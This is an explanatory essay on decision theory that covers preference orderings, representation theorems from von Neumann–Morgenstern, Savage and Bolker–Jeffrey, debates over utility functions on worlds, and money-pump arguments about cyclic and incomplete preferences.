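# Agents as preference orderings: what the model assumes, what it can represent and what it leaves out

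## The model of an agent as a preference ordering

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and values. In its standard model, which is also used in economics and much of artificial intelligence, an agent ranks the alternatives from worst to best and takes the highest-ranked one it can get. The model can describe a person picking a holiday, and at least one textbook also applies it to a thermostat.

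### Ranking alternatives

The model begins with a set of alternatives, which theorists usually choose to be mutually exclusive. The agent compares them using a single relation, "at least as good as", written A ≽ B. The evaluation is the agent's own, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preference from the impersonal claim that A is better than B. It allows the agent to be an individual or a collective.

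That relation also defines strict preference and indifference. An agent strictly prefers A to B when it ranks A at least as good as B but does not rank B at least as good as A. It is indifferent between them when it ranks each at least as good as the other.

A preference ordering is a ranking by "at least as good as" that meets two conditions:

- Completeness: for any two alternatives A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
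- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because indifference is itself a judgment that two options are equally good. Someone who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda has no ranking of the two losses, not even as equally bad, and completeness rules that out. Many choices also don't require a complete ranking. A person who knows that she prefers A to B, C, D and E can choose A without ranking the other four.

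Transitivity rules out circles of strict preference. If an agent ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, no alternative ranks highest, so the agent cannot follow the rule "take the highest-ranked alternative". Transitivity also rules out some preferences that contain no such circle. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. A drinker who cannot taste a one-grain difference is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but strictly prefers the first cup to the last. Transitivity would require the drinker to be indifferent between those two cups as well.

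Numbers are a convenient way to represent a preference ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holiday destinations as an example. If a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and 1,000, 0 and −5 represent it equally well. An assignment of numbers is a utility function if it gives A a number at least as high as B's exactly when the ranking places A at least as high as B. For a finite set of alternatives, a utility function exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive.

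Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of Jill, who writes her alternatives on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. She then numbers the lines, using any numbers that increase up the page. Utility in this sense is a line number, not pleasure or usefulness, and a higher utility is not the traveller's reason for choosing Cardiff. If the flights to Cardiff have sold out, the traveller books Bangkok, which is one line down.

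### Adding probabilities

Suppose the traveller can have Bangkok for certain, or toss a coin for Cardiff or Amsterdam. The ranking of the three cities does not determine which option the traveller prefers. Averaging the numbers does not help, because different numbers that fit the same ranking give different results. With 1, 2 and 3, the coin toss averages 2, the same as Bangkok. With 0, 10 and 11, it averages 5.5, well below Bangkok's 10. With 0, 1 and 10, it averages 5, above Bangkok's 1.

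A preference ordering doesn't show how far apart the alternatives lie. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring these distances with gambles. To place Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff, we find the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller considers a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so its utility is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

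With utilities of this kind, averaging makes sense. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁ × u(o₁) + p₂ × u(o₂) + … + pₙ × u(oₙ)

For the coin toss this gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Bangkok for certain has 0.75, so the traveller takes Bangkok. The scale is still partly arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has to be at 4 and the coin toss comes to 3, so the traveller still takes Bangkok. Hausman compares this with temperature, where convention fixes the zero and the size of a degree but not the proportions between gaps. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among lotteries meet a short list of conditions will rank them as if by this formula.

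Money is a poor measure of utility. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth point out that most people would rather have a million dollars than a coin toss for two million or nothing, although both options average out to the same sum. They describe a cautious agent who gives up a sure half million for a chance at a million only when the probability of winning is above 73 per cent. If receiving nothing has utility 0 and receiving a million dollars has utility 1, then half a million has a utility of about 0.73 for that agent.

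Outside lotteries, the probabilities are not given, so expected utility is calculated from the agent's degrees of belief. In Hausman's example, Amy sees a lost dog and wonders whether to approach it. She thinks that if she does, there is a probability of 0.6 that she will get it back to its owner, 0.3 that it will run away and 0.1 that it will bite her and then run away. Hausman assigns no utilities, but suppose that leaving the dog alone and seeing it run away both have a utility of 0, returning it has 1 and being bitten has −10. Approaching then has an expected utility of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so Amy keeps her distance. If being bitten has a utility of only −3, the expected utility is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and she approaches the dog.

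### What a preference is

Theorists disagree about what "prefers" means. On one reading it describes a pattern in choices: Amy prefers A to B if she chooses, or would choose, A when she could have had B. Her preferences are then automatically complete, so long as she has to choose something. On the other reading, a preference is a state of mind, a judgement that one thing is better than another, which together with her beliefs explains what she does. Her preferences can then be incomplete, since she may have formed no judgement about some options. Most philosophers and decision theorists take the second view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, find that economists tend to speak approvingly of the first view but use the second in their work, because they explain markets by what buyers and sellers want.

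Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces philosophers' interest in the model to two separate questions: how one ought to act, and what an action reveals about the mind of the person acting. If experimenters find that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, that counts against the model as a description of people, but it may not count against the model as advice. Hausman compares this to arithmetic, where people's mistakes do not show that the rules are wrong.

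### How the model became standard

For Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, utility was a measure of pleasure and pain. William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras gave the maximising of utility a central place in economics from the 1870s. Vilfredo Pareto argued around 1900 that nobody had an accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure, and that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons of better and worse. In the 1930s John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen went further and wanted to remove measurable utility from economics altogether. Saying that X has more utility than Y came to mean that the person prefers X, whereas earlier economists had used utility to explain the preference.

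The historian of economics Ivan Moscati doubts the first part of this usual account, as Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists* reports. Measuring a thing, in the classical sense, meant finding a numerical ratio, and the later distinction between ordinal utility (which only ranks options) and cardinal utility (which also measures the distances between them) fits the early authors badly.

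Expected utility has a separate and older origin. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli were reasoning about the utility of gambles before Bentham wrote. By the early 1940s the theory had few supporters left among economists, as Moscati recounts in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern revived it in 1944 by starting from preferences and constructing utilities from them. Ten years later Leonard Savage extended the method to cases like Amy's, where both the probabilities and the utilities have to be derived from the agent's own preferences. Criticism came almost at once, including experiments that Maurice Allais published in 1953, but it had little effect for a while. Blume and Easley describe research on alternatives as a backwater for the next twenty years.

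Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the model for a practical reason. If a machine's only goal is to fetch coffee, that goal doesn't tell it what to do when the coffee has run out or would take half an hour. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2* points out that a ranking of coffee over orange juice over tea would still guide the machine in those cases. Poole and Mackworth's lecture slides (2023) also start from the statement that agents have preferences over outcomes.

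In the third edition of their textbook (2023), Poole and Mackworth call an agent purposive if it has preferences or goals, and they group all other agents as "nature". Whether an agent is purposive, they write, is "a modeling assumption that may, or may not, be appropriate". A modeller may need to include the preferences of a drug-sniffing dog, but may be able to treat a dog that merely wanders through the scene as part of the surroundings. A thermostat has preferences "embedded" in it, such as one for a pleasant room temperature, although it arguably does not know that it has them. Their range of agents extends to society itself, and the first edition included even the wind and gravity, because it defined an agent as anything that acts in an environment.

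This view is less strict than Hausman's. He holds that preferences in economics are subjective states that, together with beliefs, cause people's choices, and a thermostat presumably has no such states. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Hausman limits his claim to human economic agents and grants that one may want to say different things about groups, animals, plants and machines. Still, a ranking that helps an engineer describe a device is different from a ranking in a person's mind, and the same formula represents both.

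### What has to be in place first

Someone must decide what the agent is before applying the model. The mathematics works equally well for a person, a household, a firm or a heating system, so it cannot determine whose preferences matter.

The agent also needs a set of options. Blume and Easley start with a set of all possible alternatives and, for each occasion, a smaller set of feasible ones from which the agent must choose. In Hausman's account, physical constraints and the agent's beliefs determine that smaller set. In both accounts, the options are settled before the agent chooses.

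Poole and Mackworth say only that outcomes are whatever the agent has preferences over, so the modeller can choose how to describe them. Hausman adopts a stricter rule from the economist Kenneth Arrow, that the description must include "everything that matters to the agent". Hausman, for example, has no general preference between a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer, but he has one at seven in the morning with cereal and a different one on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. If the descriptions leave out the time and the weather, his preferences appear to keep changing.

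The last assumption is that the ranking is stable. Economists treat preferences as known and fixed before the choice, as changing only rarely, and as independent of the context and of the other options available. Hausman lists these assumptions but acknowledges that experiments cast doubt on both stability and independence of context, and that changing one's preferences is not irrational. He defends stability mainly as a simplification that makes the theory usable. Blume and Easley add that most economists no longer claim that people come to market with preferences and beliefs already formed. In their two examples, however, rational expectations (where people's forecasts match what their own choices bring about) and game theory, the model determines the beliefs but still takes the payoffs as given.

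If the agent, its options, the description of its outcomes and its ranking are not simply given, what does that imply for the model of an agent as a preference ordering?

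## From a ranking to a utility function

Given an agent, a set of alternatives and the agent's ranking of them, a representation theorem shows that if the ranking meets certain conditions, a utility function of a certain form describes it. The main theorems differ in what the agent has to rank and in how much the resulting numbers mean.

### Counting, and where it fails

When the set of alternatives is finite, a utility function can assign each alternative the number of others the agent ranks strictly below it. For the traveller, Cardiff gets 2, Bangkok 1 and Amsterdam 0.

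This works for any two alternatives A and B. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity everything below B is also below A, so A's count is at least as high as B's. If A is not at least as good as B, then by completeness B is strictly above A. B's count then includes A and everything below A, so it is higher than A's.

Without completeness, it is still possible to assign numbers so that the option the agent prefers always gets the higher one, but an option's higher number no longer means that the agent prefers it. Blume and Easley trace this kind of utility theory to work by Robert Aumann in 1962.

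Counting doesn't work when an alternative has infinitely many others ranked below it. If we can still list the alternatives, we can give the first on the list a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. The utility of an alternative is then the total weight of everything ranked below it. But a plane has too many points to list, and some rankings of them have no utility function.

The standard example of a complete and transitive ranking with no utility function is a lexicographic ordering, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. Suppose a factory manager ranks machines by safety and uses output only to break ties, where safety and output can be any real numbers. If this ranking had a utility function, then at every safety level a machine with output 1 would have a higher utility than a machine with output 0, which leaves a gap between the two utilities. Every such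 gap contains a fraction. The gaps for different safety levels cannot overlap, because the manager prefers the less productive machine at a higher safety level to the more productive one at a lower level, so each safety level would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such utility function exists.

In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu gave a condition that excludes such cases. A ranking is continuous if, whenever a sequence of alternatives that are all at least as good as A approaches an alternative B, B is also at least as good as A, and the same holds for "at most as good as". Every complete, transitive and continuous ranking of the points of a plane, or of a space with more dimensions, has a utility function. The manager's ranking is not continuous. Machines with no output and safety levels of 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on all rank above a machine with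 safety 1 and output 1, but the machine they approach, with safety 1 and no output, ranks below that machine.

Continuity is sufficient for a utility function but not necessary. Someone who cares only whether she has any money at all has a discontinuous ranking of sums of money, but a utility of 1 for having some and 0 for having none represents it. The manager's ranking also has a utility function if safety is measured in whole points. If x is safety and y is output, which is zero or more, then x + y/(1 + y) ranks the machines correctly, because the output term never reaches 1 and so cannot outweigh a point of safety. An agent can therefore have an orderly ranking without a utility function, and whether it has one may depend on how finely the modeller divides the alternatives.

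### Lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to an agent that ranks lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. In a common modern version it has four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The other two hold for any lotteries L, M and N:

- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
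- Independence: L is at least as good as M if and only if a gamble on L or N is at least as good as a gamble on M or N, where the chance of N is the same in both and less than 1.

Continuity rules out absolute priorities, much as Debreu's condition does. If someone prefers gaining a penny to gaining nothing, and gaining nothing to dying, they must consider some gamble between the penny and death exactly as good as gaining nothing, though its chance of death may be extremely small. Independence means that the agent's ranking of two gambles doesn't depend on the part they have in common.

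The proof uses the same measurement that placed Bangkok at 0.75 between Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Suppose the traveller also finds Dublin exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, so Dublin's utility is 0.4. By independence, a coin toss between Bangkok and Dublin stays exactly as good when each city is replaced with its equivalent gamble. The toss then becomes a lottery with only Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes. The chance of Cardiff is ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.575, which is also the expected utility of the original toss. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and the traveller prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

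If u describes the preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, since this only changes the unit and moves the zero. No other utility function describes them when used to calculate expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who both rank the cities in this order and both place Bangkok three quarters of the way up. For one of them Cardiff is a dream come true, while the other thinks it is only the least bad option. Their preferences are identical, so the theorem can't be used to tell which of them would gain more from the trip.

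### Probabilities from bets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent knows the probabilities. Savage dropped that assumption, so he had to derive both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. His model distinguishes states of the world, which the agent cannot control, from outcomes, which it cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state, and the agent ranks the acts.

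We can infer a person's probabilities from her preferences between bets with the same prize. If she prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, she considers rain more probable than heads. Longer series of tosses make the measurement finer. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, which we can suppose she considers equally probable. If she finds the bet on rain as good as a bet on 300 of those sequences, her probability of rain is 300/1,024, or about 0.29. To make this exact, Savage required that the set of states could be divided into ever less probable pieces, which requires infinitely many states. With the probabilities known, her preferences between gambles determine her utilities as before. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is again unique except for its zero and unit.

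Savage also needed a version of independence, his sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states don't affect which act the agent prefers.

The division into states, acts and outcomes is demanding. A state cannot depend on what the agent does, so Amy, who is deciding whether to approach a lost dog, cannot use "the dog bites me" as a state. She needs something like "this dog bites people who approach it". Savage's agent must also rank every possible act, meaning every assignment of outcomes to states. One such act gets the dog safely home if it bites people who approach it and gets Amy bitten if it is gentle. She will never have that option, and it is hard to say what it would be, but the theorem depends on her ranking it.

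An outcome must also be equally valuable in every state. Edward Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives an example of preferences that break this rule. Suppose that someone is indifferent between having only an umbrella whatever the weather and having only sunglasses whatever the weather. They would most like to have the umbrella when it rains and the sunglasses when it is dry, and would least like the reverse. No assignment of one utility to the umbrella and one to the sunglasses can produce this ranking. Savage's defenders would redescribe the outcomes, for instance as staying dry or getting wet.

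### Ranking propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey did without the division. In his theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent ranks them by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for it. Each proposition receives a probability P and a desirability D, and for any two propositions that cannot both be true,

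D(A or B) = [P(A) × D(A) + P(B) × D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

If Amy approaches the dog, there is a 0.6 probability that she gets it home and a 0.3 probability that it runs away. If the first outcome has a desirability of 1 and the second 0, "it gets home or runs away" has a desirability of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and "A or B" must lie between A and B when they are incompatible. A further condition, Bolker and Jeffrey's impartiality, makes it possible to compare probabilities without bets. Suppose A and B are equally good, C is better than both, and no two of the three can be true together. If A is more probable than B, "A or C" ranks below "B or C", because A has more weight in the first combination than B has in the second. If the agent ranks the two combinations equally, A and B must be equally probable. Impartiality requires this test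 to give the same answer for every suitable C.

This approach does not require Amy to rank impossible acts or to have a set of complete possible worlds in mind. A world would be a proposition that settles every question, and there are none in Bolker's theorem, because it assumes that every proposition except the contradiction can be divided into more specific ones.

The drawback is a weaker uniqueness result. Suppose A and its negation each have a probability of ½, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. We can multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + D/2, where D is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. A then has a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of about 0.67, and its negation has 0.25 and −2. The weighted average is still 0, and the ranking is the same. This change preserves the ranking of all propositions as long as none has a desirability of −2 or lower.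 The same preferences therefore fit an agent who considers A as probable as its negation and one who considers it three times as probable.

A ranking of propositions by probability would determine a unique probability function. Steele and Stefánsson (2015), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a result that two probability functions on an infinite domain of this kind are identical if they order all its propositions the same way. But that ranking would be an input beyond the agent's preferences.

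### Demski's case against a utility function on worlds

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, recommends Bolker and Jeffrey's approach over a view he calls reductive utility. On that view, a rational agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, its preferences are a utility function on those configurations, and the function is computable, meaning that a program can calculate its value to any desired accuracy.

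One of Demski's objections is that if the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, its utility function has to include a way of detecting beauty in arrangements of quarks. He would start from whatever the agent can think about, so that tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks.

His other objection is about computability. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. A history is then a string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the push. A program can search for the 1, but if the agent never pushes the button, the search never ends. The utility function is discontinuous at that history, because histories with later and later pushes, all worth 10, converge to one worth −10. Debreu's condition rules out this kind of discontinuity.

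If the agent assigns expected utilities directly to propositions, it never has to evaluate a whole history. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never push the button, 1/4 that it will push it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a push, the probability of "never" is 2/3 and the expected utility is about −3.3. After two days, they are 0.8 and −6. Each update is simple arithmetic. Demski points out that an agent that reasoned like this would push the button at once.

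Demski would ultimately go further and base the theory on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted. The agent could then revise its expectations in any way that did not make it too easy to exploit through a series of bets, and it would need no utility function. He admits that where delay has some benefit, such an agent might put off pushing the button forever while still believing that it would eventually push it.

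Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on theories of learning agents, agrees in her review that defining an agent's utility function on today's physics is a problem, because the agent would have to redefine it whenever physical theories changed. But she finds only a hint of a solution in Bolker and Jeffrey, since they do not specify the language of the propositions or how observations change their desirability. She also considers their approach unnecessary, because a utility function can be defined on people or on wild nature, with physics added later as a more detailed model of how those things behave.

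She is less convinced that anyone needs uncomputable utilities. When utility is discontinuous, there may be no best policy. If each day's delay brought a small bonus, pushing the button on any day would be worse than pushing it later, and never pushing it would be worst of all. She also argues that Demski's arithmetic is easy only because of the probabilities he chose. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pushed on the day whose number equals the number of steps the program takes to halt. The probabilities for any finite number of days are computable, but the probability that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute. The expected utility is therefore uncomputable too.

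Demski replied that he wanted to allow the widest range of preferences that nobody could exploit, so as not to exclude some that people have. Kosoy's example shows that Bolker and Jeffrey's theory does not guarantee this by itself, and the case for the theory rests more on the problem about physics. Even if Demski is right, he rejects less than his title suggests, because Bolker and Jeffrey's agent still has a complete and transitive ranking of propositions, though it has no utility function on worlds.

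### The same preferences from different minds

Each of these theorems derives numbers from an agent's preferences, but this doesn't show that the numbers were in the agent all along and produced the preferences. The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed why in 2000. If an agent's preferences fit expected utility with probabilities p, the same preferences also fit a description that measures belief with b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. This is not a probability measure. For a fair coin, heads and tails each get 5.5, which adds up to 11, but the certainty that one or the other will happen gets only 10. The description also uses a different decision rule, in which the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by b and then subtracts the utility once.

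For the coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, this gives (5.5 × 1 − 1) + (5.5 × 0 − 0) = 4.5. For Bangkok it gives 10 × 0.75 − 0.75 = 6.75. Every option's value is nine times its expected utility, so the ranking stays the same. Savage's theorem gives only one probability function, but it does not rule out other measures of belief combined with other rules.

Elliott replies that Zynda's two descriptions differ only in notation. Physicists could measure length on a scale where the lengths of rods laid end to end multiply instead of add, as long as they also rewrote the laws that mention length. The new scale would not change the rods. Likewise, b and its odd rule may describe the same confidence as the other description, and the same way of combining it with desire.

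That seems right about Zynda's example, but Elliott has another that is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent considers rain and dry weather equally probable. A second agent gives rain a probability of 0.8, and its utilities are the first agent's multiplied by 0.625 if it rains and by 2.5 if it stays dry. Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 are both 0.5, the two agents rank every act in the same way. Yet only the second agent expects rain, and it cares four times as much about what happens in dry weather as about what happens in rain. Elliott accepts that these are different states of mind. Savage's theorem excludes the second agent only by assuming that utilities do not depend on the state, and an observer who sees only choices cannot check that assumption.

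Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue more generally that representing an agent as having certain beliefs and desires doesn't show that the agent has them, just as a cash machine can be represented as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences satisfy all the axioms, receives a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger but still acts to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, but these no longer match his beliefs and desires.

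A psychological law might ensure that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms has the matching beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the evidence is against such a law for actual people, who often violate the axioms, and that there is no evidence about imaginary people who never violate them. One could also define "utility" as whatever number the theorem produces. Then everyone who has utilities maximises them by definition, so advising people to maximise utility gives them no guidance.

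They find the same gap when the theorems are meant to show how an agent ought to choose. If preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, then an agent ought to be representable as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't follow that the agent ought to maximise it. In their example, drinking a glass of fine whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones. If he pours it down the sink, he can still be represented as maximising expected utility, provided his preferences as a whole match those of some possible puritan.

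The usual reply is that decision theorists have only ever claimed that agents choose as if they maximised expected utility. Blume and Easley say that only a "strawman" believes the mind runs a maximising algorithm. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even theorists who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should interpret the preferences in their models in terms of behaviour. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks that probabilities and utilities are better understood as real mental states when the aim is to describe people, but that norms for choice require the "as if" reading.

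Meacham and Weisberg think this reply concedes the argument, because saying only that an agent should choose as if it maximised expected utility amounts to saying that its preferences should satisfy the axioms, which was the starting assumption. That is a little too harsh, because people can accept assumptions without seeing what they imply. For example, someone might find each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms plausible and also want to give the worst possible outcome more weight than its probability warrants, and the theorem shows her that the two are incompatible.

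## Arguments that a rational agent must have an ordering

A representation theorem applies only to preferences that already meet its conditions, so showing that a rational agent must meet them takes a separate argument. The best-known one is that someone whose preferences break the conditions can lose money and get nothing for it.

### The money pump

Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. She has a ticket to Cardiff. A dealer offers to swap it for a ticket to Amsterdam if she pays a dollar, and she accepts. She then pays a dollar to swap Amsterdam for Bangkok, and another to swap Bangkok for Cardiff. She has her first ticket back and is three dollars poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

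The argument has four premises:

1. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay a little for each swap in the cycle.
2. Together the swaps return the agent to where it started, with less money.
3. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
4. If certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational.

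It follows that cyclic preferences are irrational, even for someone who never meets a dealer. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an easily understood example. An academic in 1955 can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. She prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is small and the better pay when it is large. A corrupt dean charges her $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes she is back to her original offer and has lost $60.

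The first premise fails if the traveller knows about all three offers in advance. She can see that she would accept the third swap, so if she accepted the second, she would end up with the Cardiff trip and three dollars less. She prefers Amsterdam, so she refuses the second swap, having paid one dollar for a trip she prefers to her original one.

The dealer can get around this by changing the offers. First he asks for a dollar to go away. If she refuses, he offers to swap her Cardiff ticket for one to Bangkok at no charge, and if she refuses that too, for one to Amsterdam. She would accept Amsterdam at the last offer, so her real choice at the second is between Bangkok and Amsterdam, and she would take Bangkok. Her choice at the first is therefore between Bangkok and Cardiff with a dollar less. She prefers Cardiff even at that price, so she pays, although she could have kept both the ticket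 and the dollar by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson extends the sequence until the agent pays over a million dollars.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) describes a money pump against agents with foresight. This kind of pump assumes that the agent will keep trusting its future rationality even after choosing irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this assumption by using decision problems in which the rational choice for an agent with foresight always ends the dealing.

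The traveller might try to avoid exploitation by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. Rabinowicz grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness. Gustafsson goes further, arguing that the traveller must act against her own preference to refuse the last offer, because she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. If making the plan has changed that preference, she has avoided exploitation by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument is meant to show she should do.

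His reply relies on decision-tree separability, his name for the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on options the agent has already passed up. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this treats agents as if they had no memory. That objection is slightly overstated, since the agent may remember everything, but its memories can't make one remaining option more rational than another. The argument against cyclic preferences doesn't depend much on the principle, because the resolute traveller has to turn down something she prefers. The argument against incomplete preferences depends on it much more.

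The argument also depends on assumptions about the agent. The person who pays the last dollar must be the one who held the first ticket. Her preferences must stay the same throughout, because otherwise she might just be paying for changing her mind between swaps. She must know the full list of offers before she starts, and she must count having a dollar less as a loss, whatever else she gets.

### Indifference and gambles

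A ban on cycles of strict preference is weaker than transitivity. The coffee drinker might, for example, like sugar and have only three cups to choose from, with one, two and three lumps. She notices only the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Because she is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, her preferences are not transitive, but they contain no strict cycle for a dealer to exploit.

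Gustafsson produces a cycle by letting chance decide which cup she gets. Suppose there are three gambles, each with the same three equally likely results. Across those results, the first gamble gives her one, two or three lumps, the second gives two, three or one, and the third gives three, one or two. Compared with the second gamble, the first gives her a cup she likes just as well in two cases and three lumps instead of one in the other, so she should prefer the first. By the same comparison, she should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first, which gives the dealer a cycle to exploit. The argument assumes that she should prefer a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better, but not that her preferences are complete.

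A similar argument supports part of the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers a sure million dollars to a coin toss for three million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of three million to a two-in-three chance of one million. Many people's choices in Allais's experiments follow this pattern. She holds a ticket for the one-in-three chance of three million, which works in two stages. She has a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss, and she gets the three million if she wins the toss. If she reaches the toss, the dealer will let her exchange it for a sure million, and she knows she would accept. Her ticket has in effect become a two-in-three chance of one million, which she likes less. So she pays a dollar in advance for a version of the ticket without the later offer, even though she could have kept the original ticket for free and turned the offer down.

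### Gaps in the ranking

Completeness is harder to defend. Robert Aumann, quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026), considered it "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory. He thought that, like other axioms, it was inaccurate as a description of people, but he also found it hard to accept as an ideal. The 2026 paper keeps much of the mathematics without completeness by using a family of utility functions. In such representations, the agent prefers one option to another when all the functions agree.

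People can usually choose between two options even when they cannot rank them, so their choosing does not show that they are indifferent. The philosopher Ruth Chang and others test for indifference by slightly improving one option. Someone who was indifferent will then prefer the improved one. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives two examples. Someone with no preference between two pots of ten dollar bills will want whichever pot we add a dollar to, so she was indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not give her one. In that case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, rather than indifference.

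In *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, Bruce Edmonds describes an agent that wants both income and love and has no way to convert amounts of one into the other. He argues that inferring a rate of exchange from the agent's choice is circular, because the utility function was supposed to explain that choice. The inferred rate would be useful only if it predicted choices in other situations, and he thinks it often would not. Chess players, for example, weigh pieces against control of the centre and time on the clock, but the weights change from one position to the next.

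Ignoring such gaps can also make an agent look less rational than it is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a rational person who has two utilities in mind and must choose between options she can't compare. An observer who assumes her preferences are complete will think she makes random mistakes.

### A pump for incomplete preferences

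Thornley credits Chang with suggesting, in 1997, a trade in which a gap seems to lead to a loss. Here A is the egg with a dollar, B is the album, and A− is the egg without the dollar.

1. An agent with a gap between A and B may trade A for B, because it does not prefer A.
2. If the gap survives a small worsening of A, the agent may then trade B for A−.
3. It ends up with A− when it could have kept A, which it prefers.
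4. Preferences that allow this are irrational.

The argument shows only that the owner's preferences permit both trades, not that they compel her to make either. If she stops after getting the album, she has traded an egg and a dollar for it, and she has no reason to complain.

Gustafsson therefore looks for a pump that leaves her no choice. He argues that she should follow a rule of caution: don't start on a path that could end in something worse than what she can have now, if it can't end in anything that she prefers. This protects her from Chang's trade, because swapping the egg and the dollar for the album could lead to the egg alone. But the same caution exposes her to a longer series of offers. Suppose that she has the egg and two dollars, that a dollar or two makes no difference to her gap, and that the dealer will stop as soon as she accepts one of these offers:

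- pay one dollar to be left alone
- pay two dollars to be left alone
- swap everything for the album and one dollar
- swap everything for the album

She reasons backwards from the last offer, which she might accept or refuse. So if she refuses the album with a dollar, she might end up with the album alone, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the album with a dollar. Caution requires her to accept it. At the offer before that, she would therefore be choosing between the egg with no money and the album with a dollar, and she might choose either. So if she refuses to pay one dollar at the start, she might end up paying two, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to what the one dollar would have bought. She therefore pays the dollar, although she could have refused all four offers.

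### Taking earlier options into account

Thornley's defence is for the agent never to choose an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. In Chang's trade, an owner who has given up the egg and the dollar for the album won't then accept the egg alone. In the longer series, if she has refused to pay one dollar, she won't pay two, and if she has refused the album with a dollar, she won't take it without the dollar. She ends up with either the album and a dollar or the egg and both dollars, and she prefers neither to the other.

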